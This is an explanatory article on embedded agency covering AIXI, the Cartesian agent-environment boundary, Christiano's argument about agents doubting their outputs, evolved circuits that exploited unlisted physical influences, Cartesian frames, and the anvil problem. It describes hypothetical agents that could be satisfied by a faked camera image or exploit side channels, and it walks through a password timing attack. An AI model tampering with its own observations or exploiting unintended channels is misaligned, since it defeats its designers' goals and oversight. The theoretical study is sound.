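# Embedded agency: AI systems that do not know their own inputs, outputs and physical limits

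## What it means for an agent to be part of its environment

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are physical parts of the world they reason about and act on. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or a delivery robot. Every known agent is part of the world in this way, because it runs on matter that the rest of the world can alter. Most of the mathematics of rational choice nevertheless describes an agent that is outside its world and interacts with it through a fixed set of inputs and outputs. This simplification has been useful in theory, but it can lead to errors in machines designed around it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warned that an agent may tend towards very risky behaviour if it does not recognise that outside forces can alter its memory or hardware.

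### The standard picture

In the usual account, agent and environment take turns. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the version on which much of the later theory builds. In cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept consisting of an observation $o_k$ and a number $r_k$, the reward. A robot vacuum cleaner roughly fits this scheme. Its actions are wheel commands, its observations are readings from a camera and a bump sensor, and its reward might be the grams of dust it has picked up since the last cycle. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its next action for every possible history of actions and percepts. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the agent's lifetime.

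Hutter represents the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, the textbook model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One shared tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and a second carries percepts back. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read or write. The agent does all its thinking on its private tape, and the environment waits for the next action, however long that takes.

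*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show how much we assume when we treat an agent as separate from its environment. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, in full, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is not in the game.

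Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. Alexei can compare inputs to a function and choose the best one, but Emmy has no such function, and her decision is itself a fact about her world. Since she will take only one action, it is hard to say what it means to compare that action with the alternatives. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. And she is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can improve herself, damage herself, or start a process in her own head that works against her.

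From this contrast Demski and Garrabrant draw four marks of an embedded agent:

- it has no well-defined input and output channels;
- it is smaller than its environment;
- it can reason about itself and improve itself;
- its parts are similar to the parts of its environment.

They add that the four do not come apart cleanly. A world much larger than the agent may contain copies of the agent, for instance, and then it is no longer obvious which outputs are its own. (A real video-game player is an Emmy too, of course. He gets tired, and somebody can unplug the console. Alexei is what remains of him as long as nothing of that sort happens.)

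### AIXI, the mathematics of Alexei

For Alexei a fairly complete theory exists. Hutter proposed it in 2000 under the name AIXI. At step $k$ of a lifetime of $m$ steps, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, and $q$ ranges over programs. Each program is a candidate world that reads a sequence of actions and prints a sequence of percepts. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that print exactly the given percepts when they receive the given actions. The first $k-1$ actions and percepts have already happened, and AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that fail to reproduce those percepts from those actions. *AIXI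 and Existential Despair* describes the agent as trying to infer a simple program that takes the agent's outputs as input and returns the agent's inputs as output.

Simpler programs get a larger weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. The weight equals the chance of writing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. This simplicity prior comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction and quantifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

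The square bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, maxima and sums alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses its next action. Each maximum picks the best action. Each sum runs over all the percepts the agent might receive, which it cannot choose, and weights each one, which amounts to taking an expectation. A chess player does something similar when she considers a move, each possible reply, and her best answer to each reply. The "arg" in front means that the expression gives the best action itself rather than its value.

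Suppose, for example, that AIXI has one step left and a choice of two buttons, and that only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The short program predicts a reward of 1 for the left button and nothing for the right. The long one predicts nothing for the left and 5 for the right. Because the short program is 3 bits shorter, it gets 8 times the weight, so we can use weights of 8 and 1. They don't need to add up to one, since multiplying both by the same factor doesn't change which action wins. The left button then scores 8 and the right one 5, so AIXI presses left. If the long program predicted a reward of 10 instead of 5, the right button would score 10 and AIXI would press it, even though the long program has only an eighth of the short one's weight.

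Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he also gives an example that limits what "most intelligent" can mean. In two possible worlds, an agent's first action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0 in every later cycle. The worlds differ only in which action leads to which reward. No agent can do well in both without knowing beforehand which one it is in, so even an agent that is not part of its environment can make a mistake it never recovers from.

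No computer can run AIXI. A computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but there is no way to tell when it has settled. AIXI's hypothesis class, the set of worlds to which it can give any probability, contains only computable worlds. AIXI is therefore more computationally powerful than any of these worlds, so none of them can contain it.

AIXItl is Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI. It considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ computation steps per cycle. These programs are candidate policies, whereas AIXI's are candidate worlds. Before it acts, AIXItl searches all proofs of a set length and keeps the policies that provably never overstate their expected reward. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining policies and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate of future reward.

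The limits $t$ and $l$ apply only to the candidate programs, but AIXItl as a whole needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle, after a setup that takes even longer. If $l$ is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, $2^l$ is around $10^{30}$. Hutter thought a direct implementation would be possible for toy environments at best.

### The Cartesian boundary

AIXI and AIXItl share an assumption that resembles René Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a border that only incoming sensory information and outgoing motor outputs can cross. Hutter's two shared tapes form such a border, which protects his private work tapes. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind "dualistic". Another Arbital entry, *Cartesian agent*, contrasts them with human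 beings, whose atoms are no different in kind from the atoms outside them.

Because of this boundary, nothing in a Cartesian world can damage or kill the agent, not even an anvil that it drops on its own head. Orseau and Ring therefore call the agent of standard reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards) immortal. They also note that its computing resources do not depend on the environment's.

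Treating an agent as separate from its environment also rules out changes to the agent's processing. Arbital's example is a psychedelic mushroom, which alters how the person who eats it reasons as well as what they sense. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist in this respect, because its actions adapt to what it perceives but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. The assumption is visible in AIXI's formula, where each later maximum stands for a choice that AIXI expects to make itself, by the same rule it uses now. AIXI can therefore consider a world where some action brings zero reward forever after, but not one where it continues to act by a worse rule.

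The boundary between agent and environment also leaves out every effect the agent has other than its chosen actions. A robot vacuum cleaner warms the room, draws current and makes noise, and none of these effects are on its list of wheel commands. Physical routes like these, which the design does not list as inputs or outputs, are side channels. The agent's thinking uses them constantly because, as Orseau and Ring observe, an embedded agent cannot compute anything without affecting its environment. The boundary leaves out action corruption too, in which a physical disturbance makes the agent do something other than what it selected.

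The boundary between agent and environment can still be useful. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give a condition under which it holds for an agent that is part of its world. One example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in this world is a patch of cells. Over one step, only the ring of cells next to the patch can influence it from outside, and over two steps, only a ring two cells wide can. They prove that if the cells that can influence the agent's internal state over some number of steps are exactly its input cells, then the agent is equivalent to a policy that exchanges actions and observations with an ordinary environment.

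So the standard picture is true of an agent that is sealed well enough. Engineers work hard to seal computers with shielding, error-correcting memory and locked doors, and this usually works. But heat, stray radiation and technicians can all reach the inside of a machine without going through its inputs, and the theorem does not cover those cases. Sealing also does not remove the limit on an agent's size. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can in principle keep enlarging the agent until it outgrows its environment, but an embedded agent always has less capacity than the world that contains it.

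### Where the term comes from

In 2003 Hutter introduced AIXI as an agent "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", meaning only that the agent had been placed in one. Orseau and Ring later gave the word "embedded" a stronger sense, in two stages. A space-embedded agent's code and memory are part of the environment, which can rewrite both, but a separate device still does the agent's computing. For a space-time-embedded agent, the environment does the computing too. This second definition is more realistic but has less structure, and Orseau and Ring grant that it may be a step backward for thinking about narrow AI because it hides the loop of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

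The field of embedded agency took its name from Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2018). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, released it partly as a series of hand-drawn cartoons. The paper version followed in early 2019, and Demski and Garrabrant substantially revised every version in August 2020. They treat decision-making, world-models, trust in more capable successors and conflict among an agent's own parts as aspects of a single problem.

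Recent work uses the term in much the same sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) contrasts "decoupled" agents, which hold beliefs about an environment, with embedded agents, which hold beliefs about a universe that includes their own policy. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan et al., 2026) distinguishes models that predict observations given actions, models that predict actions given observations, and joint models of how the two unfold together.

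An agent that models only what lies outside itself cannot represent facts about its own behaviour, even when those facts would make prediction simpler. Baltieri and colleagues give the example of a hidden coin that an agent can either toss again or leave alone, with only a noisy reading of it each time. To predict the readings under every possible course of action, a model must distinguish infinitely many states of belief, because the agent might leave the coin alone for any number of turns. If the agent never leaves it alone more than twice in a row, a finite number is enough.

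### What such an agent does not know

A dualistic agent built from ordinary hardware will be ignorant of at least three things that its design treats as settled.

An embedded agent may not know which physical events are its inputs and outputs. People make this mistake on video calls when they wrongly believe their microphone is off. For an agent running on a computer, the "action" could be the last step of the program, the voltage on a wire, or the movement of a motor connected to that wire. These events usually occur together, so the agent's experience gives it little reason to distinguish them until one occurs without the others.

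An agent may also be wrong about what can change it. A man who has had three glasses of wine has to judge whether he is fit to drive with the brain that the wine has affected. A program has the same difficulty with a memory fault or an edited configuration file, and a dualistic program does not even represent the possibility that such things could happen to it.

AIXI also doesn't account for the time and energy its thinking would use. In its formula, time moves only when the agent acts, so deliberation takes no time. Orseau and Ring point out that a real machine built to that specification would compute forever and never act. AIXItl does answer in finite time, but its designer fixes the time limit in advance and the calculation ignores energy. A mobile robot using AIXItl could therefore run out of power while still working out the way to its charger.

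## How an agent can be wrong about where its inputs and outputs are

The laws of physics describe charges, forces and fields without classifying any of them as inputs or outputs. An engineer who calls a camera a robot's input and a motor its output is describing what those parts are meant to do. The names are convenient because the parts usually work as intended. But a program that picks actions by their predicted results has to treat some physical event as the thing it picks, and several events are candidates.

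### From a variable to a moving box

For example, a warehouse robot might have to push a box across a room. Its program stores the number 5, meaning "forward at half speed", in a variable. A second program copies the 5 into a register, a small memory cell in the motor controller. The controller turns that number into a voltage, the voltage drives the motor through a fuse, and the wheels move the robot and the box forward.

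Now suppose that each link sometimes fails, independently of the others. In one case out of ten, a safety program overwrites the register with a zero. In one case out of ten, somebody has pressed the emergency stop, which keeps the voltage at zero. The fuse has blown in one case out of ten, and the wheels slip in one case out of five. Moving the box earns the robot 10 points. Instead of pushing, it can call a worker by radio, which always earns 6. The best choice depends on which event the designer counts as the robot's output:

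| Event that counts as the output | Chance that the box then moves | Expected points for pushing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable holds 5 | 0.58 | 5.8 | Call |
| Register holds 5 | 0.65 | 6.5 | Push |
| Voltage rises | 0.72 | 7.2 | Push |
| Motor turns | 0.80 | 8.0 | Push |
| Box moves | 1.00 | 10.0 | Push |

The warehouse is the same in every row. The rows differ only in which failures the robot considers, because the design assumes that nothing can go wrong before the output.

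The choice of output also limits what the robot can learn. If its log records the contents of the register as its actions, a command that the safety program overwrites is recorded as a decision to stand still. The robot will then keep valuing a push at 6.5 points however long it works, because the log doesn't show this form of action corruption. Counting the variable as the output avoids that error, but it doesn't settle where the output is, because some earlier event in the processor produced the 5 and a memory fault can change it afterwards.

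Inputs have the same ambiguity. Light enters the lens, charge builds up on the sensor, a chip converts the charge into numbers, and the numbers arrive in memory. Any of these events could count as the input, and for some agents the choice affects what they are trying to achieve. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on how agents might model themselves, distinguishes agents that value states of the environment from agents that value their own observations. A picture of a clean floor taped over a cleaning robot's camera would satisfy a robot that values the image in its memory, but not one that values a clean floor.

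### Choices that seem to have no effect

An agent might even conclude that it has no outputs at all. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *AIXI and Existential Despair* that this is likely to happen to a physical approximation of AIXI. In his example, the agent runs on a computer inside an indestructible box, with one wire for inputs and another for outputs. The laws and starting state of its universe have a short description, which the agent can work out. Given that description, specifying the signals on the wires takes another 10,000 bits.

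Like AIXI, the agent looks for short programs that take its outputs and return its inputs. Christiano compares two of them:

- **Model 1:** the agent's outputs set the voltage on the output wire, and everything else follows physical law.
- **Model 2:** everything follows physical law, and the program ignores the agent's outputs.

In both models, the agent's percepts are the signals on the input wire.

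The agent's commands travel down the output wire, but Model 2 can compute the right voltages without using the agent's record of its own choices. The computer in the box is part of the universe, so when Model 2 simulates the laws of physics, it also simulates that computer and the voltages it puts on the wire. Both models therefore reproduce every past percept.

The models differ in what they predict for actions the agent didn't take. Let $f_1(y)$ and $f_2(y)$ be the percepts that Models 1 and 2 predict from a sequence of outputs $y$. For the sequence that the agent actually produced, $f_1(y)=f_2(y)$. For any other sequence, $f_1$ may give different percepts, while $f_2$ gives the same ones as before. AIXI decides by comparing counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if an agent took an action it may not take. AIXI can't learn from its past experience which model to use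 for them, because it has only ever produced one sequence.

That leaves the simplicity prior, which favors Model 2 because only Model 1 has to specify where the output wire is and how to set its voltage. Christiano puts the difference at around 10,000 bits, which gives Model 2 about $2^{10000}$ times the weight of Model 1. One commenter suggested that a program that had already located the input wire could find the output wire using few extra bits. Christiano agreed that this would reduce the difference, but thought it would still be large enough for his argument.

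Believing Model 2 would not by itself ruin the agent's decisions. Under Model 2 every action leads to the same reward, so it adds the same amount to each option's score. Model 1 could then determine the choice, even if the agent gave it little weight.

Models of intermediate length cause the trouble. Christiano's example, Model 3, is like Model 2 except that a large reward follows if the agent ever outputs a particular 19-bit string. If this exception takes 100 bits to describe, Model 3 is still 9,900 bits shorter than Model 1. The agent would therefore output the string to see what happens, get no reward, and move on to a similar model with a different string. Christiano calls the example intentionally silly because the real mixture of models would have more complicated effects. He concludes that the agent's behaviour would be almost entirely arbitrary.

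### Replies to Christiano

Model 2 ignores the agent's record of its choices but still includes the computer that drives the output wire, so it predicts the same signals as Model 1 while the wire is intact. If somebody cuts the wire, Model 2 predicts the consequences of that too. One commenter misread Model 2 as being right only when the wire has been cut, and objected that the two models can't both be perfect predictors because Model 1 is right when the wire is intact.

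Another commenter thought the strange models would cancel out, because for every model in which a certain string brings a reward, there is one of the same length in which it brings an equal penalty. The agent would then have no reason to try the string. Christiano had compared this idea to discussions of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is a reason to believe in God, and he thought complete cancellation "outlandishly unlikely".

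His numbers support this claim. If a model like Model 3 has $2^{9900}$ (about $10^{2980}$) times the weight of Model 1, then cancellation to within one part in $10^{2000}$ would still leave a remainder with far more weight than Model 1. Rewards and penalties also need not be symmetric, because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward could lose far more from an unknown string than it could gain.

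A stronger objection is that AIXI's programs receive the actions as given and have to reproduce only the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter write this as $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$, the probability that environment $\nu$ produces percepts $e$ when the agent takes actions $a$. (They also study a version of AIXI that predicts actions and percepts jointly.) Model 2 therefore gains nothing by predicting the output wire, and Model 1 can use the agent's record of its actions without having to generate it. If the world simply returns each output as the next input, the program "copy the last output" is very short, whereas Model 2 would have to simulate a universe with a computer in it to get the same result. In such a world, AIXI would learn that its actions matter.

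Christiano's example is different because the agent already needs to simulate the whole universe to predict everything else it sees, and that simulation already includes the output voltages. His argument is therefore strongest for an agent with a nearly complete physical model of the world. A real agent would not have such a model, since it can't run a full simulation of a universe that contains it.

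Christiano also considers an approximate agent, which could check Model 1 against nearly every signal on the output wire but would have time to check only a few of Model 2's predictions. Model 1 would then explain more, so the agent might favor it even though it is longer. He doubts that this would protect the agent for long. Many people believe that brains obey physics even though they can't simulate one, and a capable agent should be able to reach the same conclusion about its computer. If it can also watch its own hardware, it sees the causes of each output before the output, so its record of choices adds little information.

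Deliberate random action could solve this problem, at least in principle. Christiano mentions that if the agent's outputs were truly random, it could soundly give zero probability to the claim that the two models always agree. Suppose the agent takes each output bit from a radioactive source whose decays no physical law predicts. Model 2 can no longer compute these bits, so it must either store each one, which adds one bit to its description, or predict it at random and be wrong half the time. Model 1 reads them from the agent's record. After $n$ random bits with visible effects on the percepts, Model 2's advantage falls from $2^{10000}$ to $2^{10000-n}$. The two models have equal weight after 10,000 bits, and after 20 more, Model 1 has about a million times the weight of Model 2. Model 3 and similar models lose weight relative to Model 1 at the same rate, because they also ignore nearly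 all the outputs.

This remedy needs more than an ordinary random-number program, which computes its numbers from a short seed that Model 2 can include. The agent also must not see the decay before it acts, because a model could then predict the output from an earlier percept. Random actions can be dangerous for a robot near a staircase. They also don't reveal exactly where the output is. The warehouse robot's register and motor would both follow its random choices, so the agent could tell them apart only if a fault occurred between them.

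No theorem settles the dispute, and the figure of 10,000 bits is Christiano's assumption. He makes a good case that an agent can't learn that its choices matter from accurate prediction alone. His forecast of erratic behaviour is less certain, because it assumes that the agent has a detailed physical model, which a real agent may never have, and that this model can predict the agent's outputs.

### Side channels

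Christiano's agent doubts an output that it really has. An agent can also have outputs that it doesn't know about, because every computer has side channels. A computer gives off heat when it works, takes a measurable time to answer, and emits radio waves as the currents in its wires change.

A program's timing can reveal secrets that its listed outputs do not. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. Its only listed output is "accepted" or "rejected". An attacker who saw only this output might need $26^8$ guesses, which is about 209 billion. But the program takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. With a precise enough clock, an attacker can try all 26 first letters, keep the one that takes longest to reject, and go on to the second letter. This takes at most $8 \times 26 = 208$ guesses. Careful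 programmers prevent this attack by making the check take the same time for every guess.

A dualistic agent can't take this kind of precaution for itself, because it doesn't count the leak as one of its actions. For example, a program that negotiates prices might refuse a very low offer at once, but think for ten seconds before refusing an offer close to its limit. The other side could then work out the limit from the delays. To the program, a quick "no" and a slow "no" are the same action, so it can't prefer one to the other.

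People also leak information that others notice. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, an essay on the difficulty of defining what people want, says this is why lying is hard, and that the easiest way to deceive others is to deceive oneself.

### Evolved circuits

Side channels can carry influences into a machine as well as out of it. Two experiments with artificial evolution produced circuits that depended on such influences, though nobody had planned this. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) describes a circuit that distinguishes two tones. He built it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and connections a computer can rearrange by loading new settings. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell in a 10-by-10 corner of the chip did and which neighbours it took signals from. The circuit had one listed input, a square wave at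 1 or 10 kilohertz, and one listed output, which was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

The circuit had no clock to time the waves with. Each cell passed on a signal in less than 5 billionths of a second, while the waves repeated every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The next generation consisted of the best string, unchanged, and 49 recombined and mutated copies of the more successful strings. At first, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts regardless of the tone. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts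 as the tone changed.

To see how the circuit worked, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and checked whether performance suffered. He found that the circuit needed only 32 cells, some of which had no connected path to the output. One of them sent its result nowhere, but fixing it severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

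The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly over the span of about 10 °C that it had experienced during evolution, but began to make mistakes when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the best circuit onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations of evolution to restore perfect performance.

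In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave by itself. The target frequency was 25 kilohertz, and the circuit could not use the capacitors that normally set the timing. Layzell used ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, and 10 of his 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

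Random arrangements of transistors rarely oscillate, so Layzell's scoring rule also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. These signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The output voltage of many of these circuits also rose when someone's hand came near.

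Some of Layzell's earlier circuits worked only while his oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

The experimenters' lists of inputs to these circuits were incomplete. The circuits themselves had no beliefs, so they couldn't be wrong about their inputs. The scoring measured how the circuits behaved in a real room, so evolution kept any physical influence that helped, whether or not it was listed. Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve new kinds of sensor in a simulation, because a programmer has to decide beforehand which influences the simulated world contains. The designer of a dualistic agent makes a similar decision when fixing the set of possible percepts.

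Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had constructed its own sensors. Gordon Pask demonstrated it in 1958. Electric current made metal threads grow between electrodes in a dish of iron salt solution, and Pask rewarded useful growth with more current. He trained one such dish to tell a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one in about half a day. Such devices are still unusual. *Metasensor* (2024) observes that evolving a robot's sensors often consists of choosing and arranging sensors from the designer's library.

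### Bridge hypotheses

To reason about where its inputs and outputs are, an agent needs a model of the physical world and a separate rule that links physical states to its experience. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this rule a bridge hypothesis. For a robot's input, the rule might be "the top left pixel is bright whenever this part of the camera sensor holds more than 5,000 electrons". For its output, it might be "whenever I choose 'forward', the voltage on this wire rises".

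AIXI has no separate bridge hypotheses. Its programs print percepts directly, so any link between physics and experience is inside the program. Christiano's 10,000 bits specify links of this kind, which he described in a comment as procedures for reading the voltage on the input wire at certain times and for setting the voltage on the output wire. Model 2 has a bridge for inputs but none for outputs.

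*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* makes the links between an agent and the world explicit with four maps. These determine what the agent observes in each state of the world, how an observation affects its internal state, what it does in each internal state, and how its actions change the world. One example is a program that tries to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe and can act only through a computer. Its possible observations are the images that a 1080-by-1920-pixel monitor can show, and its possible actions are keystrokes and mouse movements. The modeller supplies the maps, but an agent that is uncertain about its own boundary would have to learn them.

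Acting at random can help an agent find out which outputs are its own. Suppose a robot sees two identical arms through its camera. It knows that it controls one of them, and something else moves the other up or down at random. The robot tosses a coin before each move to decide whether to raise or lower its arm. If the left arm follows the coin ten times in a row, the robot can be fairly confident that the left arm is its own, because the other arm would match all ten tosses by chance only once in 1,024 tries. People do much the same when they wave at a row of security monitors to find out which one shows them.

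A bridge hypothesis also makes a change in a sensor easy to explain. If someone puts a yellow filter over the camera, the robot can keep its model of the room and change only the rule that links light to pixels.

The bridge rules that link the robot's model of the world to its experience need a penalty for complexity. Without one, the robot might conclude that it is a stone, because a table that pairs each successive state of a stone with the next camera image would fit its experience perfectly. Such a table would be about as long as the video, so a simplicity prior would give it almost no weight. The choice is harder when a simple world with a complicated bridge and a complicated world with a simple bridge may fit the same experience, because no measurement shows how to divide the penalty between the world and the bridge.

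### Cartesian frames

Bridge hypotheses treat the position of the boundary as a fact to discover. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) instead treats a boundary as one of many possible ways to divide the world into an agent and an environment. Let $W$ be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over $W$ consists of a set $A$ of acts, a set $E$ of environment states, and a function that maps each act $a$ and state $e$ to a world $a \cdot e$. A small frame can be drawn as a matrix in which the agent chooses the row and the environment determines the column.

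Suppose that the warehouse robot can push the box or call a worker, and that its fuse is either whole or blown. This gives four worlds:

- $w_1$: the fuse is whole and the robot moves the box;
- $w_2$: the fuse is blown and the box stays where it is;
- $w_3$: the fuse is whole and a worker moves the box;
- $w_4$: the fuse is blown and a worker moves the box.

The frame is

$$\begin{array}{l|cc} & \text{whole} & \text{blown}\\ \hline \text{push} & w_1 & w_2\\ \text{call} & w_3 & w_4 \end{array}$$

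The 2021 paper presents part of a larger theory that Garrabrant had published online in 2020. In the larger theory, an agent can ensure a set of worlds $S$ if at least one row lies entirely inside $S$:

$$\exists a\in A\;\;\forall e\in E:\quad a\cdot e\in S$$

The robot can ensure that the box moves, because the box moves in both worlds of the "call" row. But the robot can't ensure that it moves the box itself, because the "push" row also contains $w_2$.

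The matrix contains no sensors, so the definition of observing relies on what the agent can do with the information. An agent can observe whether the world is in $S$ if it can make its behaviour depend on that. For any two acts $a_0$ and $a_1$, it must have an act $a$ that works like $a_0$ if the world turns out to be in $S$ and like $a_1$ if it doesn't:

$$\forall a_0,a_1\;\exists a\;\forall e:\quad \begin{cases} a\cdot e=a_0\cdot e & \text{if } a\cdot e\in S\\ a\cdot e=a_1\cdot e & \text{if } a\cdot e\notin S \end{cases}$$

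Let $S$ contain the two worlds in which the fuse is whole, $w_1$ and $w_3$. To observe $S$, the robot would need an act that pushes when the fuse is whole and calls when it is blown. The matrix has no such row, so the robot can't observe the state of its fuse. If an engineer connects a warning light to its program, the robot gains two acts:

$$\begin{array}{l|cc} & \text{whole} & \text{blown}\\ \hline \text{push} & w_1 & w_2\\ \text{call} & w_3 & w_4\\ \text{push if whole, call if blown} & w_1 & w_4\\ \text{call if whole, push if blown} & w_3 & w_2 \end{array}$$

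Every combination now has its own row, so the robot can observe the fuse. It can now also ensure that it calls a worker exactly when the fuse is blown.

These definitions make inputs and outputs properties of the whole matrix, so nobody has to label them beforehand. The robot controls whether it calls a worker, because it can ensure either outcome. It observes whether the fuse is whole. An agent cannot both observe and control the same fact, because it would then have an act that made the fact false whenever it was true and true whenever it was false, which is a contradiction.

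Which of the agent's behaviors count as separate acts also depends on how finely $W$ describes the world. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two rows with identical entries as the same act. If the worlds record only the negotiating program's answer, its quick "no" and its slow "no" have identical rows and count as one act. The timing is then a side channel, which in these terms is a difference that $W$ is too coarse to represent. If the worlds also record the time of the answer, the two become separate acts.

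The theory doesn't specify which frame a designer should use. If the designer counts the motor, which is beyond the fuse, as the robot's output, the column for a blown fuse disappears. Only one column remains, containing $w_1$ and $w_3$, and in this frame the robot can ensure that it moves the box itself.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare frames using morphisms. A morphism from one frame to another translates the first frame's acts into the second's, and the second's environment states into the first's, so that the outcomes agree. The second agent can therefore ensure everything that the first can. The original two-row frame has morphisms both to the frame with the warning light and to the frame without the blown fuse. Adding the light improves the robot, but leaving out the blown fuse only makes the description more optimistic, and the existence of a morphism doesn't distinguish the two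 cases. The theory also assumes that the agent can freely choose a row, but doesn't explain how a physical machine does so.

### Is an approximate boundary good enough?

An engineer might reply that a machine needs only a boundary that works well enough. A processor has a definite number of pins, and people can connect a motor to it without solving a philosophical problem.

Ordinary electronics supports this view. Most digital chips don't behave like Thompson's, because their designers restrict how the parts can interact and usually use a clock to keep them in step. Thompson also proposed testing each evolved circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that circuits which relied on the quirks of a single chip would score badly. He was hopeful that this would work, but not certain.

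Such precautions work best against disturbances that somebody has thought of. A delay of a microsecond does no harm until an attacker starts to measure it. An automatic search for better designs can produce one that depends on an influence nobody would have thought to test, such as a nearby soldering iron. So the engineer's answer is reasonable for a warehouse robot with a fixed design and no adversaries, but less so for a system that has adversaries or can redesign its own hardware.

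A boundary can also be wrong when all the hardware works. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* imagines an AI system that infers what its operator wants from keyboard input. A cat sometimes walks across the keys, so the programmers add a filter, which removes the cat's typing but also some confusing and important messages from the operator. The essay argues that a person has no exact output channel, so it isn't enough for the system to be uncertain about where the channel is.

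One commenter replied that useful AI systems will need common sense anyway, and that common sense already deals with most such problems. The commenter granted that a system must also use its common sense when it interprets instructions, but expected that giving the instructions in ordinary language would probably be enough. The essay's author answered that common sense would not help if the system's goal referred explicitly to the keyboard, because the system might know that a cat had typed the message and still have no reason to ignore it. Their disagreement is about the system's goal, so a more reliable keyboard would not resolve it.

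## When the world changes the agent itself

An agent can be wrong about its cameras and motors and still have a sound rule for making decisions. But radiation, a technician or a falling object can change that rule, the memory it relies on, or the machinery that carries out the agent's choices. A dualistic agent may predict such an event in detail and still plan as though it will go on making choices afterwards.

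### The anvil

The best-known example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Anvil Problem*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's reference pages, quotes his claim that AIXI and AIXItl will eventually drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens".

Suppose engineers could build a close approximation of AIXI and put it in a robot. The robot has watched anvils crush other computers, so it can predict that an anvil would crush the computer in its own chest and that its arms would then stop moving. But AIXI's formula assumes that it will choose every later action, so every possible world it considers still receives those actions as input, even after the computer is destroyed. The robot therefore plans actions for times when it predicts that its computer will no longer work.

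This could make the anvil look attractive. Say that the robot has 100 steps left and earns 1 point per step by working. Dropping the anvil takes one step and earns nothing. The robot thinks there is a 95% chance that the anvil won't affect its later rewards, and a 5% chance that it will unlock 10 points per step. Its expected total for dropping the anvil is

$$0.95\times 99+0.05\times 990\approx 143.6,$$

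compared with 100 for working, so it drops the anvil. If it also gave a 50% chance to receiving no reward after the anvil falls, and halved the other two probabilities, the total would be about 72 and it would keep working.

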